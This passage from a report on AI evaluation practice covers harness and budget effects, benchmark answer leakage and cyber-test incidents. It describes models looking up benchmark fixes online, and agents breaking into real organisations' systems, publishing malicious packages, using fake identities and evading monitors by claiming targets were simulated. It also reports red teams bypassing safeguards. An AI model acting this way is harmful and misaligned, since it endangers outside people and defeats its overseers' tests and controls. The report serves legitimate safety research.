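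A claim about the product needs no correction, because a company giving its staff Fable 5 with fallback needs to know what answers they will receive, including those written by Opus 4.8. All 300 runs count, and the bound is 1.0%, provided that the staff send a similar mix of prompts and the safeguards stay the same. If the staff send mostly risky prompts, the relevant runs are the 90 fallback runs, which alone give a weaker bound of 3.3%.

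The 90 runs contaminate the evidence for any claim about Fable 5 itself, because it did not answer those prompts in the test. This matters whenever Fable 5 might later answer such prompts, which could happen if an attacker gets past the classifiers or if Anthropic narrows them to reduce false positives, as it did for biology.

Running without fallback can also distort a control test. Suppose the monitor in the opening example runs this way on Fable 5 through the API. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, and a monitor has to read dangerous actions. If the classifiers block 60 of the 200 planted actions, the monitor gives no verdict on them. Software that stops every action without a verdict would record 60 catches that the monitor never made. If the company later moved the monitor to a model without these classifiers, the monitor would have to judge such actions for the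 first time.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Blocks and fallback answers contaminate a capability test, and switching the safeguards off removes both. A result from Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards is good evidence of what an attacker could gain by defeating Fable 5's classifiers, but it doesn't show what an ordinary Fable 5 user can get.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for alignment, including whether the model deceives users or cooperates with misuse. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for the answers that Fable 5 writes. Fallback answers from Opus 4.8 probably make little difference, since Anthropic found a similar level of misaligned behaviour in that model.

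The phrase "safeguards off" is also ambiguous. Cyber defenders got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Its announcement describes that version as Fable 5 in one passage and as Mythos 5 in another. A test report therefore needs to list which safeguards were off.

The opposite mistake is to test with stricter safeguards than the product has. Anthropic ran its own cyber evaluations of Fable 5 in a mode that blocked responses without falling back to Opus 4.8, and found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. This supports a claim that Fable 5 contributes nothing to such attacks when nobody tries to evade the safeguards; the evaluations did not test evasion. But a user of the apps would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, subject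 to that model's own safeguards. The product's capability on these tasks is therefore that of Opus 4.8, which may be well above zero.

Tests of OpenAI's cyber monitor differed in both the model and the safeguards used. OpenAI's red teams spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor using GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during that work. OpenAI thought that the newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, could change some results, but probably not significantly. The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor set to block, and found a general method of bypassing the protections in about 10 hours. In the released product, flagged traffic could go to GPT-5.2 instead, and testing the blocking version could not show how GPT-5.2 would answer those requests.

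## Harnesses, token budgets and access to the answers

Two testers can run the same model on the same questions and report very different scores. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA was at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but its score there on a test called MMLU was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the difference to the software used to present the questions and mark the answers.

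### Three programs for one exam

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Hugging Face compared three programs for running it: the original from the test's developers at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the EleutherAI program.

All three programs showed the model five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differed slightly. Only the original program and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject. HELM and EleutherAI's program put "Question:" before the question, and only EleutherAI's put "Choices:" before the options.

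They also had different ways of reading off the answer:

- The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the highest as the model's answer.
- HELM let the model write its answer, and gave a mark only if it wrote the right letter.
- EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

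Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 20%, the other three letters 10% each, and some irrelevant word 30%. The original program marks the model correct because A is more probable than B, C or D. HELM marks it wrong because the model would write the irrelevant word. In EleutherAI's program, the result also depends on the probability the model gives to the wording of each option.

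The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models that Hugging Face tested.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with EleutherAI's program than with the other two. This put it behind Falcon-40B, which it had beaten by about 7 points with the other programs. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 7 points higher with EleutherAI's program, so adding a constant would not convert the other programs' scores into EleutherAI's.

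The original program and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points for all eight models, so most of the gap probably came from scoring complete answers, although the missing subject line and the word "Choices:" may have contributed. Hugging Face compared whole programs, so its figures can't separate these effects.

EleutherAI's program was then changed to match the original, so an "MMLU score from the EleutherAI harness" can refer to either of two measurements. Hugging Face published the commit hashes of the three programs it had compared, so readers can still recover them. In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* still reported several issues that made published MMLU scores hard to compare. CRFM responded with a leaderboard that uses standard prompts and includes every raw prompt and prediction.

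### METR's new software and corrected analysis

METR's time horizons depend on more software than a multiple-choice score does, because an agent has to work through each task with tools. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to AISI's framework Inspect. It also added 73 tasks and removed 15, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228, and revised 53 others.

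METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed a substantially different harness. The table shows some of the changes in the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
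|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide (GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes). Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days by the new estimates, compared with 165 days by the old ones.

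To find out how much of this came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores, and both did better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models tested in both had nearly the same horizons in each. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for the overall trend, but GPT-4o's estimate on the old tasks was still about a third lower in Inspect.

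The estimates changed again in March, although no model had repeated a task. METR (2026) explains that it calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the fitting program mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow.

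This matters most for strong models, because few tasks are longer than these models' horizons, so the program has to extend the curve beyond most of the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The formula then gives h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if β is 1 but 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other choices in the analysis can affect the result more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private ones. When METR counted the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper.

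Anyone who claims that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon therefore has to name the task suite and the version of the analysis code, as well as the model and harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction with its date and links to the code and data, so readers can recalculate the estimates.

### One model in several harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks, keeping the task instructions, the time limit and most of the system prompt the same.

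| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 to 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | about 840,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 to 1.5 million |

Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points across the harnesses, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

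That factor may be too high. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task, or roughly 750 per turn. This is very low for an agent that would normally resend its instructions and earlier messages on every turn, so Goose may not be counting everything the model read. Vats and Golev consider the factor robust because it uses each harness's own total, but they also list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

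The harness also affected how the agents failed. With OpenHands-SDK, agents ended 14 of 100 runs by accepting a plausible but wrong solution, which never happened with the other two harnesses.

Other evidence suggests that a specialised harness doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple harness, ReAct, in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%. METR acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were still rough. Both products are also designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help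 even though there was no user.

Harness features may matter more on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves the important parts of an interaction as it grows. Tests without compaction would have underestimated what the model could do.

### More tokens, higher scores

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. A low budget penalises some harnesses more than others. OpenCode averaged about 570,000 tokens per task with Qwen, so a limit of 200,000 would probably have ended many of its runs early.

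AISI has measured how the token budget affects performance on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. If the 59% is a relative gain, it would take an agent from 10 steps to about 16 on one of these ranges, which has 32 steps.

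AISI deliberately uses a much lower token limit for its shorter cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness make results comparable over time but understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

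The effect of a larger token budget depends on the test, and is sometimes small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. Average scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. But the FrontierMath result came from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

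Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A small fixed budget can therefore understate both a new model's ability and its improvement over the previous model.

The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic in a cyber test, since an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked, but someone who asks a difficult medical question may have no way to tell which of several answers is right.

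### When the test contains the answer

Access to the answers can also raise a score. SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that programmers have already fixed. Testers give the agent the project as it was before the fix and check its work with tests written for the real fix. But a Git repository stores the project's history, so a copy made after the fix usually contains the fix, and resetting the files to an older version doesn't delete it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that the original harness reset the files this way and left the full history available to the agent.

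Deleting the history may not be enough. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also recovered code from build files and from other copies of the project on the test machine. The fix is usually online as well. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, reports that agents looked for the project and its solution on GitHub after the company cleaned up its local copies.

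In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor found that the model had located the fix or the corrected file online in 57% of the attempts, and had found the fix in the project's history in 9%. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the attempts that passed.

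Cursor then repeated the tests with the history removed and network access restricted to sites that distribute software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Standard set-up | Restricted set-up | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
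| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up but lower than both in the restricted one.

Opus 4.8 retrieved answers more often than it needed them. If 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those passes account for about 55 of its 87 points. Yet its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor removed access to the fixes. If its other passes were unaffected, the model could solve on its own about three-quarters of the tasks where it had used a retrieved fix.

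The restrictions also stopped agents from reading documentation online, which may explain some of the fall in scores. But Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on either benchmark under the same restrictions, so they did not make the tasks much harder for every model. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, since Jain found that agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the benchmark made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commit history.

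Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It has its own benchmark, CursorBench, and Jain argues for tests that use non-public code, as CursorBench does. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score there reliable.

A separate audit by Datacurve, which also has its own benchmark, supports part of the finding. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve reviewed attempts by Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro and judged more than 12% of them to be cheating. This seems to conflict with the tiny drop Cursor measured for Opus 4.6. One explanation is that the model looked up fixes it could have written itself, and another is that the two companies used different prompts.

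These results make progress on the benchmark harder to interpret. According to OpenAI, the best scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming ability probably explains much of that rise, but some may come from models getting better at finding the answers.

Removing the answers doesn't fix a test that accepts wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from a repaired second version of SWE-bench Pro and found that incorrect code could pass 23 of them. In one case, the code was just a table of the 16 inputs that the test used.

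### A fixed harness or a tuned one

Evaluators disagree about whether to fix the set-up, so that models are comparable, or tune it to show what a capable user could get.

AISI uses a fixed set-up for its cyber trend and accepts that the results are understated. METR chooses a harness for each model by testing on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. This gives each model a fairer chance, but part of the difference between two models' scores may then come from their harnesses. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex because users are likely to rely on it. OpenAI also makes Codex, and METR's result for GPT-5 suggests that a good general-purpose harness can do at least as well as Codex.

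McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting scores across a wide range of token budgets, so that readers can compare two models at the same budget and see whether either is still improving at the largest one. This settles the dispute about budgets but not about harnesses, because each model's scores at those budgets still come from only one harness.

To show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, testers need a tuned harness and a budget as large as a serious attacker might afford. They should also report the expected cost of a success, as OpenAI recommends. If an attempt costs $50 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford.

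To claim that one model is more dangerous than its predecessor, testers need to run both in the same set-up, preferably at several token budgets. If they change the harness between the two models, they should run at least one model in both harnesses, as METR did when it moved to Inspect.

Whether the agent should be able to look up published answers depends on what the test is meant to show. A test of whether a model can find unknown security flaws has to keep published solutions away from it. If the test is meant to show what an attacker could do to systems with known flaws, looking up published information is part of the ability being tested, and blocking it would make the model look safer than it is. Testers could give the agent an offline copy of that information instead of internet access.

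A test meant to support a claim about safeguards needs to attack them with a tuned harness. OpenAI reports that AISI's red team used Codex to build such a harness when testing GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and found a general way past them.

A control claim needs both approaches in the same test. In the opening example, the testers should give the attacking side a tuned harness and a large token budget, because the deployed agent may have both. But they should run the monitor with exactly the harness and budget it will have in deployment. If the monitor can use 20,000 tokens on each action in the test and only 2,000 in deployment, its 200 catches do not show how well it will work with the smaller budget.

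## Cyber tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

A test can allow or forbid internet access, depending on the claim being tested, but the testers need to know whether it does. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its own cyber tests had been connected to the open internet by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude models found the connection and broke into the systems of real organisations.

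The tests were *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag) from another machine on a simulated network. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. According to Anthropic, the internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. As is usual in capability tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block misuse of released models.

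### Four incidents, seven runs

A second report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and added a fourth incident. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | Runs | How the model described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
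| Internal research model | 1 | Part of a replica of the internet, and finally a real company | The model stopped its attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | The company's system stopped responding (in the run studied most closely) |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | The token budget ran out |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's production data.

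These environments had other faults besides the open connection. The internal research model lost its target midway because the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work. Scoring these two runs as ordinary failures would have understated the models' ability, just as a tight memory limit does.

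Internet access can also let test runs affect each other when testers treat them as separate. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, and in at least one of them the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Each run on a sealed network starts from the same state, but a run on the internet can change what the next one finds, so these four runs may provide less evidence than four independent runs would.

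### The search for other cases

Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the first three incidents the next day.

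Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. The runs included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

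That result makes it unlikely that there are many other serious cases, but it doesn't show how many the search could have missed. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search was thorough, since a search with only a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the search. The result covers only cases of "similar or worse severity", so there may be milder ones.

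Most of this effort went into working out whether each run could reach the internet and what it connected to, which a record made during the run would have shown. Before a run, testers can check whether access is possible by trying to reach an outside address from every machine in the environment. During the run, they can log every outside address the machines contact to see whether anyone used that access. Checking only the agent's own machine would not have been enough here, because the internal research model reached the internet through its targets.

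A transcript is a poor substitute because it contains only what the agent wrote and the responses it received. A web address in it may belong to a real site, a simulated one, or one the model remembers from training. Some network logs apparently existed, since Anthropic wrote in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs" more thoroughly. Logs would not have shown which connections were attacks. Somebody would still have had to read transcripts, but only those from runs that had contacted the internet.

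A network record would also show how many runs had a working connection, which neither report gives. Six harmful runs among 141,006 is a rate of about 0.004%. Many of those runs may have had no working connection, so this figure may understate how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them.

### From an operational failure to a fault in the model

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three then under review, stopped once it recognised a real company.

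By September Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

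The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the explanations have different implications. If the models were misinformed, the runs are weak evidence of how they would treat systems they knew to be real, and the remedy is to fix the network. If the models would have carried on even knowing the systems were real, the misconfiguration exposed a tendency that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. The company says its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

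### Re-running the transcripts from the middle

Anthropic investigated this by *resampling*. It cut a transcript at a chosen point, sometimes edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. If an edit changes how often the model then does harm, the behaviour depends on the edited text.

Mythos 5 could recognise output from real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the output as real for only 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated for 72% and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

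Adding more signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet reduced that share to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

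Reminders of the task's limits worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since then.

Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to added evidence that the company was real. Its output already described the company as real, and adding a registration record for an established business hardly changed how often it went on to access the company's system (69% of runs before, 67% after). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of that access involved reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

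The most important correction concerns the internal research model, whose decision to stop had looked in July like a sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original run had given a misleadingly good impression. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if it tends to make the same choice each time, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

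The harness also affected the outcome. In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could use a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When started from the point where it had found that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

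These rates measure how the model behaves after a particular history, not how often a fresh run would get that far. The resampled model has already read many turns of its own misbehaviour, which may make it more likely to continue misbehaving. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the tool outputs. Language models also graded most of the results, so comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

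Mythos 5's answers about its situation also depended on when Anthropic asked. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was near zero. The figure rose to about 40% after the harness compressed the model's earlier context for the second time, so the harness also seems to have changed the model's stated view.

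### Replicating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic also built two new tests. In the first, an AI system acting as auditor created a simulated internet and gave each model a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. The second gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action (first test) or tried to cross the sandbox boundary (second test).

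| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models on this measure. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by the company's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often.

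Anthropic cautions that these percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. It adds that impossible tasks with unclear limits may be rare in ordinary use, and that the ranking of the models could depend on details of how the auditor works.

The models were right that they were in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. These runs therefore can't show whether a model does harm only when it correctly sees that nobody will be hurt, or whether it calls any situation a simulation when that would let it continue.

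For Mythos 5, the original incident helps to settle the question, because the model gave the same justification then and was wrong. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no comparable incident. Both behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulation, and Mythos 5.1 also did so fairly consistently when Anthropic resampled the real transcripts with it. But at the decision point taken from the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost never backed off, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Whether newer models appear safer in this respect therefore depends on which situation the testers replay.

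Anthropic has some evidence that training explains part of the difference. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments designed to teach the model to accept limits, and released the other. It now calls removing those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so they have the same weakness as the replication.

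### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several of its monitoring systems on the three transcripts it had studied in depth. This was in effect a small control test that used real misbehaviour instead of a red team's attacks.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
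| Auto mode in Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

The classifiers' perfect record supports the claim that the released products would have blocked such an attack, but it doesn't provide a way to monitor a cyber test. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, so they would also have stopped a properly isolated test. Anthropic does not use them in cyber evaluations for that reason. When given only the models' actions, they also flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many before the models had reached the internet.

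Auto mode, which checks each action before a coding agent carries it out, did badly on the internal research model. Anthropic suggests the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode had instructions not to block. Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's blocks, though only in simple ways, and Anthropic did not test enough to say how often these attempts would have succeeded.

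The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event. It combines Opus 4.8, which is instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, with a second filter. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning along with its actions. Mythos 5 had reasoned that the environment was simulated, so the monitor classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

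Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. In the internal research model's run, the monitor did not flag the actions or their results, and caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. One option would be to review each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either review raises an alarm. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either kind of review.

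A network record would help here too. The false statement in the prompt reached the monitor through the agent's reasoning, and the monitor had no independent information about whether the environment was simulated. With a list of the outside addresses contacted, it could have checked the claim.

The company in the opening example could make the same mistake. If its testers plant 200 bad actions with no reasoning attached, or with reasoning in which the agent openly states the action's bad purpose, the monitor may catch them all. That result would not show whether the monitor can catch an agent that gives a plausible excuse in its reasoning, whether or not the agent is trying to deceive anyone.

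Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these transcripts. That is a weak test because the monitors were built after the incidents, and they have yet to be shown to work on cases their designers had not seen.

### AISI's test, in which internet access was deliberate

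AISI had a similar incident in the same month, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its cyber tests normally ran with open internet access and with cyber classifiers disabled, so that AISI could measure what a capable attacker could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents working on a simulated network acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

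AISI could report a rate because it knew that all the runs had internet access. It ran seven models 122 times in total. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These figures are hard to interpret because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

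In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but the faulty prompt can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since agents also took them in some runs where they had everything they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that no one had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

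AISI discovered the activity within days, whereas Anthropic's oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI found it because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. It had no monitoring specific to the evaluation.

Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in simulated copies of its original test. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

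AISI's results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI edited the summary of earlier work that the model received to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read, and its experiments with reminders showed that such information quickly loses its effect. This explanation is a guess, since the two teams also used different scenarios.

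Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports its finding that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

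Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. This seems right for a model like Mythos 5, which wrote the same thing while connected to the real internet. But the recommendation doesn't solve Anthropic's problem with the percentages, because a harmful action in a simulation may be evidence of a fault without showing how often the fault would appear in real use.

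### What AISI changed

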